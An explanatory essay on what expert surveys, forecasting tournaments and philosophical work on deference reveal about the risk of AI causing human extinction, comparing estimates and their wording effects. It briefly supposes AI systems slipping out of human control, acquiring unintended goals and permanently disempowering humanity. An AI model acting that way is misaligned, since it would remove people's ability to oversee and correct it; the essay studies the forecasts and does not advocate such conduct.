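# Expert opinion and forecasting contests as guides to the existential risk from AI

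## The question, the groups who answer it and the terms they use

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or will leave people alive but permanently without prospects or control over their future. This has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Outsiders have to rely on stated opinions. AI researchers, people who study AI risk, staff of the companies that build the systems, and practised forecasters have all given probabilities, which range from almost zero to almost one.

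This disagreement reached a very large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within a day he was backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). He also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as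 low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, had given far lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to 88 of them in 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that their median forecast for human extinction from AI was 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Hubinger's figure is more than 300 times the one for 2050, even though his decade ends some fourteen years sooner. Part of that gap may exist because the superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

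The essayist Richard Hanania argues that laypeople can generally trust experts when they agree, but that experts on this subject can't agree on anything. In the December 2024 survey he reproduces, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

### Who gives the estimates

The broadest group is AI researchers who publish at the main conferences and in the main journals, whatever they think about catastrophe. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These researchers can claim to know how the systems work and which technical obstacles the field has overcome. But most of them do not study how a civilisation might end, and building a technology gives little practice in predicting its effects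 on the world.

Specialists in AI risk have spent years studying how a system might come to pursue goals nobody gave it, the proposed defences, and the objections to both. Their opinions are weaker evidence because of how people join the group. Someone who finds the danger implausible seldom makes a career of studying it, so the average specialist would sound worried whether or not the danger is real. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect, and it arises when people's opinions influence whether they end up in the sample. The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had averaged 16.2% on a closely similar question. The organisers had changed the wording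 slightly and two years had passed, so self-selection may not account for the whole difference.

Company insiders are the current or recent founders, executives and employees of companies that develop leading AI models. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it is reckless not to take them seriously, because they work with models the public has not yet seen. It also reports critics' charge that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them.

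Superforecasters are the only group here who qualify by having made accurate forecasts. Most of those forecasts were on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within months or a few years. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that such accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates, or to unprecedented events. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100 involves all three.

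Some people belong to more than one group. Hubinger is an insider and a specialist, and Hinton is an AI researcher who worked at Google until 2023. Studies that compare two camps usually use the term "domain experts" for people whom the organisers picked for their knowledge of a subject rather than for a record of accurate forecasts. In studies of AI risk, the term can cover both ordinary researchers and risk specialists.

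### What counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and comparably severe loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction is narrower, and the XPT's organisers defined it as a world population below 5,000. In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With about 8.3 billion people on Earth, the threshold is about 830 million deaths.

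An event can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A plague that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. If machines permanently held all power but kept humans fed and comfortable, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and it would not count under either the extinction question or the global catastrophe question in the XPT.

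P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. People often give it without a date or a definition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that "doom" has become a catch-all for everything from criminals with AI-designed weapons to systems that slip out of human control. The same article gives both Hubinger's figure and a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These figures don't show that Amodei is the gloomier of the two, because his was for things going "really, really badly", which might include disasters that most people would survive.

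How much the definition matters shows best where one panel answered several versions of the question. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a set of them to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the US public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

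| Event caused by AI | Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | none | – | 62% | – |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | slow AI progress by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

A journalist could truthfully report 62%, 10% or 0.08% from this table as the experts' estimate of disaster from AI. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did, so people who think extinction very unlikely can still expect AI to do serious harm.

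A looser threshold explains another alarming result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's global catastrophe involves more than 800 times as many deaths, and single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion.

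Dates cause as much trouble. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% in an interview that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites, and named no period. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the risk were the same in every decade. Someone who gave 10% per decade would then have to give 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, for the 74 years to 2100. So Irving may hold roughly Hubinger's view over a longer stretch, or a much darker one, and the number alone cannot settle which. (Few people in this debate think the risk really is constant. Hubinger himself considers present chatbots a low extinction risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), and worries about much more capable systems that may come out of AI improving AI.)

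Other figures are conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated assumption holds. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate would also depend on how likely he thought regulation or a slowdown was, and on the risk in that case. If he put these at 50% and 10% (both values are invented), his overall figure would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Low estimates can also rest on an unstated assumption. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay observed that forecasters who see little risk may be assuming that governments will intervene, in which case their low estimates are not an argument against intervention.

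A few of the most famous numbers may not strictly be forecasts. In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that the chance of AI causing extinction in the coming decades was 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had already objected that the figure was based on neither science nor research. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. This is a fair defence of the warning, but it also means that his 10% should not be used in a calculation as though he had measured it.

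### Medians, means and scores

Reports of group opinion usually give either a median or a mean, and on this subject the two differ a great deal. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 81% ÷ 5 = 16.2%. Grace and colleagues got the same median and mean from 1,321 researchers when they asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes.

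In the invented group, one person's answer of 65% accounts for four-fifths of the mean. If that answer rose to 95%, the mean would rise from 16.2% to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Changing the 1% answer to one in a million would lower the mean only to 16.0% and leave the median unchanged. Quoting only the median therefore leaves out a frightened minority, whose answers may account for most of the mean. The XPT and LEAP figures above are medians.

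The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% probability scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

Forecasters are judged on their average score over many questions, because the result of a single question reveals very little about skill. Extinction provides one question at most. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger's 10% will score about 0.01 and a forecast of 0.03% will score practically zero, which is a tiny difference. Nor would that outcome show that his estimate was wrong, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. If humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

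Tim Harford, the Financial Times columnist, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert forecasts. He tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast concerns the death of all humans. Tetlock now takes part in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from those that kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller disasters and score those forecasts, but it is an open question whether accuracy on the smaller disasters carries over to the larger ones.

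### Three policies for an outsider

One policy is to defer to experts, which means moving one's belief towards theirs because they hold it, without judging their reasons. Most people do this with medicine and bridge-building, where practitioners see their mistakes and largely agree with one another. Experts on AI risk have had no such feedback and disagree, and an outsider must first decide which of them to ask. The median estimate of the risk among AI researchers is 5%, while Nate Soares, a risk specialist who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

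Another approach is to defer to people with a proven record of forecasting. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum writes in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* that, for most questions about the future, they look up the aggregate forecast on a prediction site and more or less believe it. They don't do this for existential risk, because none of the aggregates looks reliable and nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The forecasters' advantage is in doubt even at short range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

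The remaining option is to set the numbers aside and judge the arguments oneself. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. He doubts that an AI system could get from designing a virus to making and releasing it. Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a system able to improve itself would find methods no human has imagined. A reader choosing between them has to decide how far intelligence alone can overcome physical obstacles, and who bears the burden of proof when the alleged danger has no precedent.

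## When another person's estimate should change yours

A warning from an AI researcher is evidence of danger only if the researcher would have been less likely to give it had the danger been small. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by dividing the probability of the warning if the danger is large by its probability if the danger is small. If the researcher would give the warning in either case, the ratio is 1, and the warning should not change the listener's estimate.

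Suppose the danger is either large or small, and a researcher would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were large and 0.4 if it were small. (These figures, and those in the examples below, are invented.) The warning is twice as likely if the danger is large, so by Bayes' rule a listener who hears it doubles their odds that the danger is large. Someone who started at 1:9, or 10%, moves to 2:9, or about 18%. A second researcher who reached the same view independently doubles the odds again. Ten such researchers in all multiply the original odds by 2^10 = 1,024, which brings the listener to 1,024:9, or about 99%.

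Researchers who do not warn are evidence too, though they seldom make the news. On the same assumptions, a researcher stays calm with probability 0.2 if the danger is large and 0.6 if it is small, so each calm researcher divides the odds of a large danger by three. With five warning and five calm, the odds fall from 1:9 to about 0.13:9, or from 10% to about 1.4%. The estimate falls because a large danger would have produced about eight warnings and a small one about four, and five is closer to four. An outsider who hears only the warnings will greatly overestimate the danger.

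The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody has measured the two probabilities it starts from. Measuring them would require a long list of technologies, some of which proved catastrophic, and a count of how often the makers of each had warned of danger. Small changes in these probabilities matter a lot. If researchers would warn with probability 0.7 even when the danger was small, ten independent warnings would raise 10% only to about 30%. For a specialist who entered the field because they were already worried, the probability of warning might be 0.95 if the danger was large and 0.9 if it was small, and one such warning would raise 10% to only 10.5%. This selection effect is a reason to give more weight to a warning from someone who used to be a sceptic.

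### Ten people with one source

The jump to 99% also needs ten researchers who made up their minds separately. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the outsider has heard one warning ten times and should stay at 18%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved this with the case of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Write H for the hypothesis that the danger is large, X for the guru's warning and Y for a disciple's. The likelihood ratio for the two warnings together is

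(P(X | H) / P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H))

The left-hand fraction is the guru's own ratio, which is 2 in the example. A disciple who always follows the guru will repeat his warning whether or not the danger is real, so the right-hand fraction is 1/1 and the total stays at 2. A disciple who follows the guru only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if he is as likely to follow when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

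Y's agreement with X counts as extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This can be true even if Y has listened to X's reasons, provided that Y also looked for objections X had missed and found that they failed. Suppose nine researchers independently check the first one's case in this way, and each would endorse it with probability 0.9 if the danger were large and 0.6 if it were small. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the danger is large by 1.5. If all nine endorse the case, the total ratio is 2 × 1.5^9, or about 77, and the outsider ends up at about 90%.

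Most real communities lie between the disciples and the checkers, and an outsider can rarely tell where. Goldman remarks that two experts who never influence each other have often learned from the same third person. Many of the arguments for extinction risk go back to a few writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The answers of the 2,778 researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 therefore amount to fewer than 2,778 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers who are not worried may likewise have picked up their view from teachers and colleagues.

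David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to fail when the followers chose their guru well. If nine capable people compared several authorities and all settled on this one, their choice is evidence that he is reliable, even if they now repeat him word for word. The calculation above omits this evidence because it takes the guru's ratio of 2 as known.

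### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman mainly considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five things the layperson can look at: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, assessments by third parties (including degrees and professional posts), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. On AI risk, the number who agree is of little use because the experts are divided and an outsider can't tell how independent they are, but the other four are somewhat more useful.

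Arguments are hard for laypeople to judge directly because some premises can be checked only by specialists, but laypeople can watch how experts answer each other. If one expert meets every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the first probably knows more, although a well-coached witness can give the same impression. This test is easier to apply to AI risk than to most sciences because much of the dispute takes place in public and in plain language. But it seldom identifies a winner. When Xing and Soares disagreed about AI-designed viruses, for example, each had a reply to the other.

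An outsider can learn from degrees and prizes that other specialists consider someone competent. Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks. But no university tests people on their ability to forecast the end of civilisation. Goldman distinguishes experts in a strong sense, who hold many true beliefs about the main questions of their field, from experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence, the arguments and who believes what. Estimates of the risk differ so widely that many of the people giving them must have misjudged the evidence, so their credentials are evidence of expertise only in the weak sense.

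He illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Staff at AI companies also have interests, which could bias their estimates of the risk upward or downward. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Researchers who need grants may habitually overstate the importance of their problem, and this could be true of people who study AI risk as well as those who build AI.

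A track record may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130. In 2000 only someone with special knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Repeated successes of this kind show even a layperson who knows no astronomy that the forecaster has special knowledge. Nobody will ever be able to confirm a forecast of extinction, but people can check forecasts of what might lead to it, such as when AI systems will manage a given task or how much harm they will do by a given year. A good record on those is some evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction, but a person could foresee every advance in AI and still be wrong about whether it kills everyone.

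*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether a layperson can reliably use such tests to get from uncertainty to a better justified judgement. That doubt seems fair for AI risk, because the tests will expose a bad source more often than they will help someone choose between two good ones.

### What practice can teach

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for reliable cues to precede the outcome and the expert has had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. Their agreement surprised them both, because Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals with superb instincts, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about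 to collapse, while Kahneman had mostly studied people whose instincts mislead them.

AI researchers meet both conditions for parts of their work. Someone who trains models all year often finds out within days or weeks whether a change improved them, and may become good at predicting what will work. Kahneman and Klein consider it normal for experts to be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Forecasts of extinction by AI meet neither condition, because nobody has seen which signs precede it and no outcome has ever corrected a forecast of it. Kahneman and Klein thought even long-term political forecasting was close to impossible, although elections and wars, unlike extinction, recur.

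They often prefer a simple formula to a human judge for noisy problems. They cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas clearly beat clinical judgement in about half and lost in only eight. But someone has to fit the formula to similar cases, and there are none for extinction.

This doesn't favour the sceptics, because a feeling that talk of extinction is absurd is just as untrained as a feeling that doom is near. The conditions also apply only to intuition, and people can sometimes calculate instead. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had never seen an atomic bomb explode, but their first one worked because they had a theory they could calculate from. The case for AI risk includes steps where people have no such theory and must rely on judgement, such as estimating how likely a system is to end up with goals its makers did not intend.

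Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about political forecasts came from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years and had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He asked them about matters inside and outside their fields. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, as Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

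In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*), Tetlock said his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term political questions. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than those who fitted everything to one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs.

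One cause of the overconfidence, which Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, is that the experts almost always worked out the odds as if their own view of the world were correct. Suppose a specialist's theory implies a 60% risk, and she is 70% sure of the theory and would put the risk at 5% if it were wrong. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%, but she says 60%. A sceptic whose theory implies 0.1%, and who is 90% sure of it and would otherwise say 20%, should give 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%. If he says 0.1%, he understates the risk about twentyfold on his own assumptions. The habit can distort very low forecasts proportionally far more than high ones.

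According to a summary of Tetlock's book by the investment site CXO Advisory, experts overestimated the chances of rare events more than dilettantes did. That is a reason to lower specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction, but it's unclear by how much, because Tetlock measured the bias on political and economic events whose outcomes he could look up. According to the same summary, the people who did best on short-term questions also did best on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own. If so, long-term forecasting is not quite as hopeless as Kahneman and Klein thought, and superforecasters' estimates deserve some weight on unfamiliar questions. However, Tetlock's long-term questions had to resolve within a study of about twenty years, and 2100 is more than seventy years away.

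### Disagreement between equals

An outsider may also have studied the subject and formed a view, and then meet someone equally well informed and careful who disagrees. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely to be right. Adam Elga defends the same rule, known as the equal weight view. If you thought beforehand that you and your friend were equally likely to make a mistake, her different answer alone doesn't show that the mistake was hers.

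Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight rule ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence on some risk really supports 5%. Ann reads it correctly, while Ben misreads it and arrives at 45%. Under the rule, both should move to 25%, so Ann has to give up a well-founded answer because Ben made a mistake. Kelly thinks she has the better reasons and may stay closer to 5%. The rule looks even stranger if both misread the evidence and arrive at 40% and 50%. After learning each other's estimates, they could settle on 45% and count as reasonable, though neither had good grounds for a figure near that.

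Kelly's opponents answer that Ben is just as convinced as Ann that he read the evidence correctly. If both are told to follow the better reasons, each will follow the reasons that seem better to them, which they were already doing. Kelly can accept that his rule is hard to apply and still hold that it is right, but the rule doesn't help an outsider who cannot tell which of them read the evidence correctly. In later work, Kelly allowed that a peer's opinion counts for something alongside the original evidence.

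The equal weight view has its own problem when applied to AI risk, for a reason Elga gave in discussing political disputes. You can treat someone as a peer only if you expect them to be right about as often as you are. People who disagree about extinction usually also disagree about how fast AI will advance, whether systems will acquire goals of their own and how well governments will respond. Each side thinks the other is wrong on all of these questions, so neither regards the other as a peer. The view therefore lets both sides keep their opinions, even though it requires two friends who disagree over a bill to compromise.

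### How modest to be

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should give their own conviction no more weight than any single peer's. On almost every question, he thinks, they should adopt the balance of opinion among their peers and those who know more. He imagines two equals, Adam and Beatrice, who have heard all of each other's arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees will do best, over many such cases, by answering 0.6. Adam knows no more than the onlooker about whether he or Beatrice is more reliable, so he should answer 0.6 too. If he answers 0.7 because he has also seen the leaves himself, he counts that evidence twice, since it already went into his 0.8.

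When critics say that the experts are biased, Lewis asks how the critics are any better. AI researchers may be poor at predicting what their inventions will do to the world. But pointing this out does not make a critic with no record of such predictions a better forecaster, and the critic probably knows less about AI.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, attacks this kind of modesty. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, asks when people should expect to do something unusually well. Yudkowsky's answer depends on incentives. An amateur should not expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because anyone who found a mistake in it could make money by correcting it. Many institutions have no such mechanism. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought had kept monetary policy far too tight, and whose decision-makers had little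 to gain personally from getting it right. Under those conditions, a visible error can persist, and a careful outsider can be right when the authorities are wrong.

Estimates of extinction risk fit that description fairly well, since hardly anyone gains or loses by their accuracy. But weak incentives do not show in which direction the experts err. A reader who distrusts the experts for this reason could conclude that the risk is far above the usual figures, as Yudkowsky does, or far below them.

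In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis divides the opposing position into two claims, that a reasonable outsider could beat the experts on many questions and that the outsider can reliably tell which questions these are. He asks for a record of successes and finds the examples in Yudkowsky's book weak, because Yudkowsky had taken the argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority and the other example is a medical treatment for a single patient. Lewis does credit Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI. A defender of Yudkowsky in the same discussion rates the circle's record much higher, and adds that experts' failure to accept a new idea is weak evidence against it because new ideas can take decades to spread through a field. New ideas can indeed spread that slowly, but experts also fail to accept many new ideas that turn out to be wrong.

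The best reply to Lewis draws on one of his own examples. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would probably have said they were. An outsider had to recognize that the question was about physics to defer to the right group, and Lewis concedes that this sort of choice comes close to judging the matter oneself. The same difficulty arises with AI risk, because superforecasters, AI researchers and risk specialists would give an outsider very different estimates.

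He suggests finding out whether the groups talk to each other and, if so, which one defers to the other. One can also look at what a third party with access to both groups decided. The American and German governments, for example, backed the physicists' view. If neither method works, he advises having little confidence in any answer. That is sensible, but it leaves a government that must act on AI without an estimate of the risk.

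Another objection is that modesty is self-defeating. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept anything as strong as Lewis's view, so a modest person ought to abandon it. Lewis answers that one should be modest about everything except modesty, and admits that this is inelegant. He points out that rival theories have similar trouble when applied to themselves.

Modesty can also damage a group's judgement. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's 0.8 and announces 0.6 instead of her own 0.4. If Charlie's own judgement is also 0.4, the average of the three should be (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53. But averaging the announced figures gives (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. One commenter on the essay reports unpublished simulations of a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn. The more they deferred to the running average, the more slowly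 the crowd approached the true weight, even though a good deal of deference made individual guesses more accurate.

Lewis recommends that people publish an estimate based on their own reading of the evidence, but act on a second one that also takes everybody else's opinion into account. People who announce a p(doom) rarely say which kind it is, so someone who averages ten of them may be counting a few people's judgement several times.

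## What surveys of AI researchers show

A collection of publicly announced p(doom)s counts some judgements several times and leaves out everyone whom no journalist has asked. A survey that privately asks thousands of researchers the same question avoids much of this, although many of them will still have read the same few writers. The longest-running such survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a page by AI Impacts, the research project she heads, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. Researchers answered that round in December 2024, but Grace's team did not publish the results until September 2026.

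### Four rounds of one survey

In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For the 2023 round it added three more conferences and a journal, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The team found working email addresses for 18,459 recent authors, offered a $50 reward, and heard back from 15% of them. For the latest round it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six places in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

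The survey's general question about extinction asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and sets no deadline. Each respondent sees only some of the survey's questions, so the numbers answering this one are far smaller than the totals:

| Round | Response rate | Answers to the general question | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
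| 2022 | about 17% | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | standard deviation of 22.1 points |
| 2023 | 15% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | standard deviation of 23 points |
| December 2024 | 10% | some of the 1,489 who saw one of three wordings | 10% | 18.3% | 26% of the 1,489 said 25% or more |

The 2016 round had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 one but did not include this question. Its respondents did divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

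The chart that Hanania reproduces gives the latest round a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25%. Portfolio's figures support the median and upper quartile, because 51% of the 1,489 people gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. They don't establish the lower quartile, but 1% would be consistent with the 2023 answers, which had a median of 5% and a gap of 19 points between the lower and upper quartiles. That gap would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%.

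The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, suggesting a much sharper rise in alarm than the mean, which rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can be 5% when 49% of respondents say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. In 2023 the share answering 10% or more was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording of the extinction question.

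Even among researchers who answer above 0%, one who says 90% gives a probability 900 times as high as one who says 0.1%. A median of 10% is therefore a poor guide to what any particular researcher thinks. With quartiles at 1% and 25%, half of the researchers gave estimates that differ from the median by a factor of at least 2.5.

The survey also gives little information about how low the lowest estimates are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. That would hardly affect the median or the mean, but it would matter a great deal for judging how confident the sceptics are.

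Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 survey all said some version of "researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity." These headlines presented the median answer as a shared opinion and left out the second half of the question, which covered outcomes where people survive but lose control of their future. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of those outcomes. Grace lists this as a weakness of the survey, and says that AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction.

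### How far the answers move with the wording

Grace's team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a survey question. One version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The question about control covers fewer cases than the general one. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* lists AI-assisted bioterrorism as one danger. If terrorists used an obedient system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the event would count under the general question but not the one about control.

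The control question got higher answers than the general one, though it should have got lower ones, because anything that counts under the control question also counts under the general one. In 2023 the 661 people who saw the control question gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general question. Given the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the means less than once in a hundred surveys. The gap was in the same direction in 2022.

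Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this well-known error in 1983. They asked people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. People rated the earthquake story as more likely, although an earthquake is only one way such a flood could happen. The words "inability to control" may have a similar effect by suggesting a cause that makes the outcome easier to imagine.

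Another 655 people saw the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. Their median was 5% and their mean 14.4%. This time the mean was lower with the deadline than without it, as it should be, but only slightly. Either researchers expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

The format of the question affects the answers more than any of these phrases does. When respondents in 2023 divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one a mean of 9.0%. When the same people were asked about extinction or disempowerment on its own, their mean answers ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. The first figure should, if anything, have been higher, because that question covered every extremely bad outcome and was conditional on superhuman machines existing. Perhaps dividing the total reminded people of the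 other four outcomes. Nobody knows whether the lower figure or the higher ones are closer to what they believe.

Even the trend depends on the question format. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome on the five-outcome question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but the mean on the general extinction question rose slightly over the same period.

Forecasts of dates shift even more, depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) had already acknowledged that her headline date was biased because it left out the much later answers about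 occupations. In the latest round, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

The forecast date for a milestone also depends on how the question is asked. Respondents asked to name the year in which the chance of superhuman performance at all tasks would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give the chance for particular years put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

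The most extreme result comes from a different group, college graduates, whom the organisers of the XPT asked to estimate existential risk from AI in two ways. One version of the question first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The answers to the two versions differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

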